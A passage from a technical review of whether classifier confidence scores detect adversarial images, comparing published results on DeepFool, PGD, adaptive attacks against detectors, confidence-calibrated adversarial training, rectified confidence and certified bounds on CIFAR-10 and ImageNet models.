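Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, and they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe. Even a small sample can be as accurate as the estimators above. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% and a biologist labels 100 randomly chosen new images, the measured accuracy will be off by about three points on average. That error is smaller than the 4.9 points for thresholded confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and it doesn't depend on the kind of shift.

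## Do adversarial attacks lower a classifier's confidence?

Some attacks lower confidence and others raise it, depending on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only needs a wrong label can stop as soon as the label changes. The altered image then lies close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. An attacker who keeps altering the image past that point can make the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

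Two classes are enough to show the difference, because confidence then depends only on how far the larger logit leads the smaller:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead))

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier of deer and foxes to label a picture of a fox as "deer". The logits in this example are invented.

| Picture | Fox logit | Deer logit | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original fox | 4 | 0 | fox | 0.98 |
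| attacker stops once the label changes | 1.9 | 2.1 | deer | 0.55 |
| attacker continues | −1 | 7 | deer | above 0.999 |

When the two logits are equal, the confidence is 0.50. With more than two classes, the confidence at a decision boundary is at most 0.50, because two classes tie for the largest probability. A monitor with a threshold of 0.80 would flag the second picture but accept the third, which has higher confidence than the original.

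Unfamiliar images tend to lower confidence because they lack the patterns that the network learned. An attacker looks for changes that add patterns the network learned for the wrong class, so an attack can raise confidence instead.

### Attacks that only just change the label

DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that will change its predicted label. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tested whether low confidence exposes images altered this way. They measured confidence with the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest, rather than with the MSP. If a classifier's two highest probabilities are 0.60 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat", the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that the top two classes are almost tied. Their rule flagged ratios above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.50 on ImageNet.

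| Images | Average MSP | Average ratio | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.74 | 0.36 | 63% |
| ImageNet, normal | 0.82 | 0.15 | 11% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.44 | 0.77 | 96% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool with a more distant label | 0.38 | 0.51 | 52% |

In the last row, the new label had to come from outside the network's top five classes for the original image. The new label then led the runner-up by a wider margin, and the rule missed almost half of the images.

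Other attacks in the same study left confidence as high as on normal images. Two attacks on CIFAR-10 were designed to change the label and get past a small detection network. Their images' average MSPs were 0.96 and 0.97, and the rule flagged only 4% and 6% of them, compared with 7% of normal images.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compared both kinds of attack on the same networks. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100. With their settings, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) only just changed the label, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) produced confident mistakes. The table shows how well the MSP detected the successful attacks, with detection rates measured at the threshold that falsely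 flags 5% of correctly labelled images.

| Attack | AUROC, VGG16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Detection rate, VGG16 | Detection rate, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 81% | 70% |
| CW | 0.96 | 0.95 | 70% | 70% |
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.56 | 18% | 31% |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.55 | 15% | 29% |

On VGG16, the MSP detected 15% of the PGD images, three times the false-alarm rate, even though its AUROC was 0.50, which usually means that a score is useless. The attack probably gave some images unusually low confidence and enough others unusually high confidence to bring the AUROC back to 0.50.

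#### Attacks in batches

Batch tests can respond to either change. Rabanser and colleagues included a simple one-step attack among the simulated shifts in their 2019 benchmark. The table shows how often their tests of all the softmax probabilities detected this attack at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over MNIST and CIFAR-10 and over batches in which 10%, 50% or all of the images were adversarial.

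| Images in the batch | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 13% | 40% | 43% | 83% | 90% |

Tests on the classifier's outputs detected the attack much more often than tests on images compressed by an untrained network, which detected it 27% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. However, this does not show that the attack lowered confidence, because the tests on the classifier's outputs are sensitive to any change in the probabilities.

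As with other shifts, a batch test is of little use when only a few images in the batch are adversarial. If 5 of 100 woodland pictures are adversarial, they change the share of scores below any given value by at most about 0.05, much less than the gap required for KS(conf) to flag a batch of that size.

### Attacks that make the wrong label confident

The clearest evidence that attacks can raise confidence comes from Kalita and Singh, who attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks in 2026. They used 500 test images in each of three runs per network. With full access to each network, they tried to make its output fit the true label as badly as possible. They did not try to evade a detector.

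The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 2, a value of 100 could become anything from 98 to 102. The table shows how well low confidence separated the attacked images from normal ones, with two sets of ordinary unfamiliar images for comparison.

| Images | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|
| attacked, changes of up to 2 steps | 0.370 |
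| attacked, up to 4 steps | 0.105 |
| attacked, up to 8 steps | 0.023 |
| house numbers | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.853 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that in about 98 of 100 random pairs of one attacked and one normal image, the attacked image has the higher confidence. Confidence separates the two groups almost perfectly, but a monitor that looks for low scores would tend to flag normal images before attacked ones.

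The reversal also affects an operator who keeps only the most confident predictions. On a mixture of normal images and images attacked with the smallest limit, the MSP separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of only 0.32, so the operator would tend to accept mistakes before correct labels. The energy score does not solve the problem, because its AUROCs for the attacked images were within 0.004 of the MSP's.

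A monitor could instead flag unusually high confidence. This would raise the AUROC of 0.023 to 0.977, but the 0.370 for the smallest changes would rise only to 0.630. It would have an AUROC of 0.110 for house numbers and would miss attacks that only just change the label. Flagging both unusually low and high scores would cover more cases, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for an ordinary confidence, such as 0.95.

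### Signals that can complement confidence

Kalita and Singh also tested their stability score, which depends on how an image's prediction responds to six mild changes: a slight rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. If S is the share of changes that leave the label the same and D is the average change in confidence, then

stability score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

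Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a fox so that the classifier labels it "deer". The label returns to "fox" under three of the six changes, and the confidence moves by 0.20 on average. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. An unaltered image of a deer might keep its label under all six changes, and its confidence might move by 0.02 on average, giving a score of 0.99.

The score can expose an attack because a smoothing operation such as blur partly removes the attacker's perturbation. Kalita and Singh compared this score with feature drift and the Mahalanobis score described earlier, both of which are based on the network's features. Feature drift measures how far an image's last-layer features move under the same six changes. The table gives the AUROCs on the same images as before.

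| Score | Attacked, up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stability | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| stability, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |

Stability beat the MSP on attacked images in all 42 runs, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment. Feature drift did even better, probably because features can move a long way before the label changes.

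The stability score depends on how the images are changed. When noise was the only change, the score reversed just as the MSP did. Faint noise evidently does not undo a strong attack, and a label with a very large lead over the others is less likely to change under noise than the label of a normal image.

None of these scores can fully replace confidence. Stability and feature drift were both worse than the MSP on house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. Stability was also slightly worse at finding these networks' mistakes on normal images (AUROC 0.904 against 0.920). A mild change usually flips a label only if the top two logits are already close, which can be read directly from the network's output. The stability score needs six additional runs of the network per image, and in a separate set of networks it made processing 8 to 15 times slower.

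#### Comparing the layers of a network

Capelli and colleagues look for disagreement between a network's layers. Their method groups similar activity patterns within each layer on the training images and records how often each group occurs with each class. For a new image, it uses these records to estimate the class probabilities separately at each layer. The score measures how closely these estimates resemble the usual ones for the predicted class. If "fox" has the highest probability at most layers but the final label is "deer", the score should be low.

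They compared this multi-layer score with feature squeezing, an older method that runs the network on filtered copies of an image and checks how much the output changes. The table below covers the two attacks that produced confident mistakes. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Network | Score | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | multi-layer | 0.78, 23% | 0.79, 27% |
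| VGG16 | feature squeezing | 0.89, 72% | 0.91, 68% |
| ViT-B/16 | multi-layer | 0.85, 49% | 0.87, 47% |
| ViT-B/16 | feature squeezing | 0.83, 63% | 0.81, 52% |

The multi-layer score clearly ranked these images better than the MSP did, but it still missed about three quarters of them on VGG16. Feature squeezing detected more of them on both networks, even though its AUROC was lower on ViT-B/16. However, it was much slower, mainly because of one filter. It added about 290 times the network's own running time on VGG16 and 180 times on ViT-B/16, compared with 2.8 and 0.95 times for the multi-layer score.

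Capelli and colleagues argue that scores based on a network's internal activity are more robust to attacks by design. Their experiments support this only for attacks that aren't built to evade the detector, because they tested no others.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested several detectors, each against a separate adaptive attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a normal score. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 steps and a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

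| Detector under attack | AUROC | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.03 | 99% |
| energy | 0.02 | 99% |
| Mahalanobis (simplified) | 0.01 | 100% |
| activity in the later layers | 0.03 | 98% |
| separate verifier network | 0.79 | 57% |

Knowing about the detector helps an attacker little against the MSP, because an attack that ignored the detector had already produced an AUROC of 0.023 in tests by Kalita and Singh. It helps a great deal against the Mahalanobis score, which had an AUROC of 0.875 against the ordinary attack with the same limit, although that test used other networks and a fuller version of the score. Evading the detector also seemed to make the attacks only slightly less effective, since those by Vashagh and Razavi-Far still produced the intended wrong label at least 96% of the time.

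The verifier is a second network that measures the support for the first network's label. It did much better than the other detectors because it was trained on adaptive attacks. Without that training, its AUROC was about 0.01. Even with the training, it accepted 57% of the attacked images when the attack limited the change to each pixel value, and 96% when the attack limited the total size of the change.

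#### The price of evasion

Evading the stability score was harder for the attacker. Kalita and Singh attacked four of their networks, using attacks that put three different levels of emphasis on keeping the prediction stable. The first figure in each cell is the share of attacks that changed the label, and the second is the stability score's AUROC for separating attacked from normal images.

| Emphasis on stability | Changes of up to 4 steps | Changes of up to 8 steps |
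|---|---|---|
| none | 98%, 0.81 | 100%, 0.76 |
| moderate | 70%, 0.67 | 86%, 0.67 |
| strong | 6%, 0.09 | 9%, 0.05 |

When the attacks strongly emphasized stability, the attacked images looked more stable than normal ones, but more than 90% of the attacks failed to change the label. The AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.05 therefore overstate how easy evasion was, because they include these failed attacks. Among the attacked images, the stability score still separated wrong labels from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82, compared with 0.50 and 0.43 for the MSP.

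An attacker cares about how many images both get the wrong label and pass the monitor. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 images under the smaller limit, and the monitor flags half of the successful ordinary attacks, a fifth of those with moderate emphasis and none of those with strong emphasis. These three detection rates are invented.

| Emphasis on stability | Wrong labels | Flagged | Wrong labels that pass |
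|---|---|---|---|
| none | 980 | 490 | 490 |
| moderate | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| strong | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Here the attacker does best with a moderate emphasis on evasion. Reporting only the ordinary attack, or only the strongest evasion, would not show this.

Kalita and Singh warn that a stronger or differently weighted attack might avoid the trade-off, and they do not claim that their score makes a classifier robust. The evidence from other detectors is mixed. The detector in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two models. Its AUROC fell as the attack put more emphasis on making the outputs agree, but was still 0.95 when that emphasis was very strong.

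#### Combining confidence with another signal

Lu and colleagues tried to make low and high confidence equally risky for an attacker. Their detector, SafetyNet, checks for unusual patterns of activity in a network's later layers. They found that adversarial images misclassified with high confidence tend to produce more unusual patterns, while those with low confidence are harder for the detector to recognise. A rule that rejects low-confidence images should catch many of the images that the detector misses.

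They then attacked the classifier and the detector together. The table shows, for three of these attacks, the share of images that got a wrong label and passed the checks. The L0 attack limits how many pixels change, and the L2 attack limits the total size of the change.

| Images | Attack | Detector alone | Detector and confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 20% | 10% |
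| ImageNet | DeepFool | 45% | 2% |
| ImageNet | L0 | 25% | 23% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 26% | 15% |

The rule was very effective against DeepFool on ImageNet but hardly helped against the L0 attack, which left the network almost as confident as it was on normal images.

These 2017 results may also overstate SafetyNet's strength. The detector converts the network's activity into coarse codes, which denies attackers the gradual feedback that most attacks need. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that such obstacles can make a defence look robust when the attack has failed to search properly. It would need tests against attacks designed for its codes before an operator could rely on these figures.

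### Images that people can no longer recognise

Attacks can also raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its label, as Obadinma, Zhu and Guo showed in *Calibration Attacks* (2024).

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which the attacker changes an image so much that people cannot recognise it but the classifier still gives it the original label. The attack turned CIFAR-10 photographs into coloured noise, while the networks' confidence stayed at about 1.0. The table compares two detectors on a ResNet-18, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

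| Images | Detection rate, MSP | Detection rate, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| heavily altered, same label | 0% | 100% |
| ordinary adversarial examples | 0% | 98% |
| house numbers | 53% | 70% |

The energy score also detected none of the heavily altered images. The results were similar for a ResNet-152 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where the MSP and the energy score detected none and the Mahalanobis score detected nearly all.

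Calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. If the original photograph showed a deer, "deer" still counts as the correct label for the noise in the test. The classifier therefore has 100% accuracy and a confidence of about 1.0, so its calibration error is close to zero. A record of a deer that nobody can see in the picture would be of little value to a wildlife survey.

The evidence about human vision comes from a pilot with only five people. They correctly named 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, which are small and blurry, and 8% of the most heavily altered ones. They chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the heavily altered photographs. The percentages for these photographs are very uncertain because they come from only 12 judgements, but the drop in accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

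The altered images still contained some useful information. A second network of a different design gave the original label to 49% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15% when random noise of the same overall size replaced the attacker's changes. On the ImageNet photographs, two networks agreed on about 10% of images at a moderate level of alteration and on none at the highest. Comparing the labels of two networks might therefore expose many of these images, unless the attacker targeted both.

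The Mahalanobis score again failed once the attacker took it into account. Its detection rate fell from 100% to zero, while at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded and the images were altered as heavily as before. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different images, failed too, so the attacker did not need to know the exact detector. Adding the MSP would not have helped, because it still detected none of the images when the attacker made the smallest adjustment that defeated the Mahalanobis score.

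Even without evasion, how well feature distance worked depended on the network and the type of distance. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score detected only 43% to 50% of the heavily altered images. On the ResNet-18, a detector based on the angle between an image's features and those of its nearest neighbours flagged none of these images.

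## Can a classifier be trained to give adversarial images low confidence?

Developers can train a classifier to lower its own confidence when someone alters an image, just as Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier network on adaptive attacks.

The usual defence, adversarial training, does not do this. For each training image x with true label y, it searches for the change δ that most increases the loss, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. The network's weights are chosen to minimise the average of

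max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is a fixed limit. If the image is a fox, the target for every altered version is "fox" with a probability of 1. The network therefore learns to be confident in the right class within the limit, but nothing in its training determines what it does with larger changes or changes of another kind. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this is why attackers can often find confident mistakes just beyond the limit.

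### Lowering the target as the change grows

Stutz and colleagues keep the search but change its aim and the training target. The search looks for the change that gives any wrong class the highest probability, which is also what an attacker needs to get past a confidence monitor. The target then slides from the true label to the uniform distribution as the change gets larger:

target = λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (uniform distribution)

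λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10, the value they used, the target falls steeply. For ten classes it works out as follows:

| Largest pixel change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Half the images in each training batch are unaltered, so the network still learns to be confident on normal images. Stutz and colleagues expect the network to also give low confidence to images altered by more than ε, because low confidence is a sensible output for almost any input, unlike high confidence in a particular class.

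The sliding target should also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Suppose a fox picture and a deer picture differ by exactly ε. Adversarial training requires the label "fox" for an altered fox picture that is identical to the deer picture, so even the best possible network gets the rarer of the two pictures wrong. With the sliding target, the altered fox picture has a uniform target, so the network can still learn both labels. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on normal images was 10.1% with the sliding target, 16.6% with adversarial training and 8.3% with ordinary training.

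### Results against attacks that maximise confidence

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that it accepted 99% of the normal images the network labelled correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, most of which directly maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table shows the error rate among accepted images, where an image counts as an error if any altered version gets a wrong label and passes the threshold. SVHN is the collection of house numbers.

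| Training images | Attack | Adversarial training | Sliding target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | same kind as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | same kind, twice the limit | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | limit on the total size of the change (L2) | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| SVHN | limit on the number of changed pixels (L0) | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | same kind as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | same kind, twice the limit | 93.7% | 92.4% |
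| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 74.4% | 23.0% |

*(Adversarial training here used half altered and half unaltered images.)*

The method helped most against kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack that both networks had trained on. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5% against that attack, but its network had more than ten times as many weights.

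With the sliding target, the monitor also rejected every image that started as random noise and was then altered to raise confidence, while the adversarially trained networks accepted 86% of such images on SVHN and 75% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, the error rate among accepted images was 8.5% with the sliding target and 12.3% after ordinary training. Part of that reduction could come from rejecting more images.

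These results depend heavily on how thoroughly the classifier is attacked. On SVHN, the new method's error was 23.6% under the most successful single attack run, but 39.1% when all 84 runs were combined. For adversarial training, the figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. A less thorough evaluation would therefore have overstated the new method's advantage.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found a larger weakness when it retested the method on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 and a threshold that kept 95% of correctly labelled images. Under a standard attack, 51.7% of accepted images had correct labels, compared with only 34.2% under an attack that aimed at several wrong classes. For TRADES, the figure fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

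### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues call the probability that a classifier gives to an image's true class the "true confidence". If the operator knew the true label, this would be a much better guide than the MSP. Among images with an MSP above 0.5, the true confidence perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It equals the MSP when the prediction is correct, but otherwise it is at most the remaining probability, which is less than 0.5.

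Since the true label is missing in use, they train a small additional network to estimate the true confidence. It takes the classifier's features as input and outputs a number A between 0 and 1:

rectified confidence = MSP × A

The ideal A is the probability of the true class divided by the MSP. If the classifier gives an altered image of a fox a probability of 0.90 for "deer" and 0.08 for "fox", the ideal A is about 0.09 and the rectified confidence is 0.08. If the image really shows a deer and the MSP is 0.90, the ideal A is 1 and the rectified confidence stays at 0.90.

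The estimate does not have to be exact. Pang and colleagues prove that the score still separates right from wrong labels at 0.5 if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the MSP is above 1/(2 − ξ). With ξ = 0.2, A may be off by 0.1 and the MSP must be above 0.56. Take two images with an MSP of 0.60:

- If the label is right, A is at least 0.9, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.54.
- If the label is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.40. The ideal A is then at most 0.67 and the actual A at most 0.77, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.46.

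The theorem's weakness is its condition on A. An attacker can search for images on which A is badly wrong, and an operator without labels cannot check whether A is wrong on a given image. Pang and colleagues estimate that only about half of the adversarial images in one of their tests met the theorem's conditions.

Replacing the MSP with rectified confidence gave small gains. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps, it raised the accuracy among accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2% for an adversarially trained network, and from 51.7% to 53.9% for one trained with the sliding target. The true confidence would do far better, with an accuracy of 88.8% in a test with a weaker attack, compared with 57.2% for the MSP.

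Pang and colleagues also tested attacks on the label and the score together. To produce a wrong label with a rectified confidence above the median for training images, an attack had to change the image 2.6 times as much as an attack on the label alone. The ratio was almost the same for a detector based on the energy score, so little of the increase comes from rectifying the confidence. A real monitor would also be easier to fool, since it accepts nearly all normal images, not just the half with the highest confidence.

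### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect an altered image than to label it correctly. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust to changes of up to size ε on a given image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it.

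From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of size ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, and an attacker alters an image of a fox by up to 4. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search for an accepted image within 4 steps of it is certain to succeed, because the original is that close and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4 steps of the altered image, and so within 8 of the original, where every accepted image has the label "fox".

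Conversely, a classifier robust to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Its accuracy on normal images is only guaranteed to match the classifier's accuracy under attack. The two results parallel one for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

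Both constructions are far too slow to use, because they search an enormous space of images. Their value is in checking claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on normal images)

and the theorem turns this number into a claim about classifiers, which researchers have tested for longer. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Twelve implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, claimed a robust accuracy of 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best one managed 30%. The published results for the Mahalanobis score implied 81% accuracy at 10 steps per pixel, against a best of 59%. Most of these evaluations had used only fixed attacks, and the Mahalanobis score fails against adaptive ones, as described above.

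The sliding target passes this check easily. Its 68.4% error on CIFAR-10 means a robust accuracy of roughly a third at nearly 8 steps, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4 steps. By the reverse theorem, that classifier can be turned into a slow detector with at least 79% robust accuracy at 8 steps, so the results of confidence-based training are well below what is possible in principle.

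The argument does not prove that any particular claim is false. The implied classifier may take an impractical amount of computation for each image, and someone might find a way to use that much computation to gain robustness. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computation does. The proof also works only if distance is measured so that two changes of ε/2 add up to at most ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels covered, does not have this property.

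The check is less informative for defences with a mathematical guarantee, because slow computation can help to prove robustness. The published guarantees still fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4 steps, and another group's detector had 37% at 8 steps.

### Proving a ceiling on confidence

Tramèr's theorem concerns altered versions of normal images. An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image, such as an otter, and alter it until the woodland classifier is confident that it shows a fox. The theorem sets no limit on detecting these images, and researchers have proved that confidence stays low around some unfamiliar images.

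The proofs use interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, and lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so it must lie between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on how far any logit can lead another. If no logit of a ten-class network can lead another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed

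1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−1)) ≈ 0.23

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) train a network to keep a proven upper limit on its confidence low for images close to those in a large auxiliary collection. They prove that their CIFAR-10 network's confidence on one picture of a chimpanzee stays below 0.227 if an attacker changes no pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by more than 0.01.

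The table shows how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images under that limit. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper bound on each unfamiliar image's confidence instead of the confidence itself.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | none |
| outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | none |
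| ceiling on 80% of auxiliary images | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| ceiling on all auxiliary images | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Outlier exposure, which lowers confidence only on the auxiliary images, gave no protection against an attack. Training for a low upper limit on confidence around those images did, but the stronger version made unaltered out-of-distribution images harder to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to auxiliary images that show CIFAR-10 classes. The network can keep confidence low around such images only by also lowering it on normal CIFAR-10 images, so the milder version leaves out the 20% of auxiliary images with the highest loss.

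Accuracy barely changed within the table, but all four networks were fairly shallow because the ranges grow too wide in deep networks. Deeper networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10.

#### Moving the proof to a second network

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this cost with a small second network, which estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. The final probability of each class combines the two networks:

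p_k = q × (classifier's probability of class k) + (1 − q) / K

Only the second network needs a proof, so the classifier can be as deep as the developer likes. If q cannot exceed 0.2 around an image and there are ten classes, the final confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attacker raises the classifier's own confidence to 1.

On CIFAR-10, the combined system was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network of the same design. The earlier method reached only about 87% when Meinke and colleagues retrained it with the same auxiliary images. For unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the combined system's AUROC was 0.898, slightly below outlier exposure's 0.911. Under attack, outlier exposure's AUROC fell to 0.009, while the combined system's was guaranteed to be at least 0.461.

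The design also fixes the problem described by the ReLU theorem, under a mild condition that held in every case checked. The last layer of the second network has only negative weights and receives only non-negative inputs, so as an image is scaled up, q falls towards zero and the confidence falls towards 1/K.

A guaranteed AUROC of 0.461 is still slightly worse than chance. The guarantee was stronger for a network that classifies larger photographs of animals (0.575 for flowers and 0.674 for aircraft) and much weaker for a CIFAR-100 network (0.173 for CIFAR-10 images). Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method then available, including theirs, gave a useful guarantee at a threshold that keeps 95% of normal images. An operator who uses such a threshold therefore has no proof that the monitor will catch a worthwhile share of attacks.

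Guarantees are still useful because tests can miss the strongest attack. Meinke and colleagues retested two earlier defences whose reported detection under attack was nearly perfect, and found that most of the published networks were barely robust, even to smaller changes.

### Smoothing with random noise

Another kind of guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, in which the operator adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. A small change to the image can shift the shares of the labels only by a limited amount, so a clear majority is safe within some radius. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, add "uncertain" as a possible result for each copy. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell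 curve, no L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(share of top label + share uncertain) − Φ⁻¹(share of second label))

can produce a confident wrong label in place of the top one. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the copies of a fox picture come out as 80% "fox", 15% uncertain and 5% "deer". The radius is then about 0.41. The radius within which the result is sure to stay a confident "fox" is smaller, at about 0.23.

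On CIFAR-10, the option to be uncertain enlarged the safe radius by up to 21%, but the practical gain was smaller. For a network trained with the sliding target, the percentage of images with a correct label and a radius above 0.4 rose from 47.8% to 48.8%. Däubener and colleagues needed about 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to estimate the shares precisely enough.

#### A faster method without a guarantee

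In 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed a method called ROSS that uses only 25 noisy copies and needs no retraining. It computes an ordinary score, such as the MSP or GEN, for each copy. It then takes the median m of these scores and their median absolute deviation d, which is small if the score is stable under noise. With a cut-off c that 95% of normal images exceed,

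final score = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + 0.05/d)

If the cut-off c is 0.80, two images with a median of 0.95 get different scores when one is more stable. The score is 1.70 for an image with d = 0.01 and about 1.03 for one with d = 0.10. An image with a median below the cut-off gets no bonus for stability.

The bonus never moves an image across the cut-off, so a monitor that uses the cut-off as its threshold would flag the same images with or without the bonus. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate for unaltered images was about 31% either way for a CIFAR-100 network. But for a CIFAR-10 network, the bonus raised it from 46% to 54%, perhaps because the test images required a slightly different threshold from the one set in advance.

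The main purpose is to resist attacks. The table shows the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network, with GEN as the underlying score, when an attacker alters unfamiliar images to look familiar.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
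| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

GEN alone fell to 0.569, 0.241 and 0.035 under the three attacks. More noise gives more protection but makes unaltered images harder to detect. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 as a compromise, but the detection rate under the strongest attack was still only 12% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

ROSS also helps against the opposite attack, which alters normal images to look unfamiliar and could cause many false alarms. With changes of up to 8 steps, the AUROC was 0.569 for ROSS and 0.260 for GEN alone. ROSS adds little processing time on a graphics processor, which can handle all 25 copies at once. With the MSP as the underlying score, it increased the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

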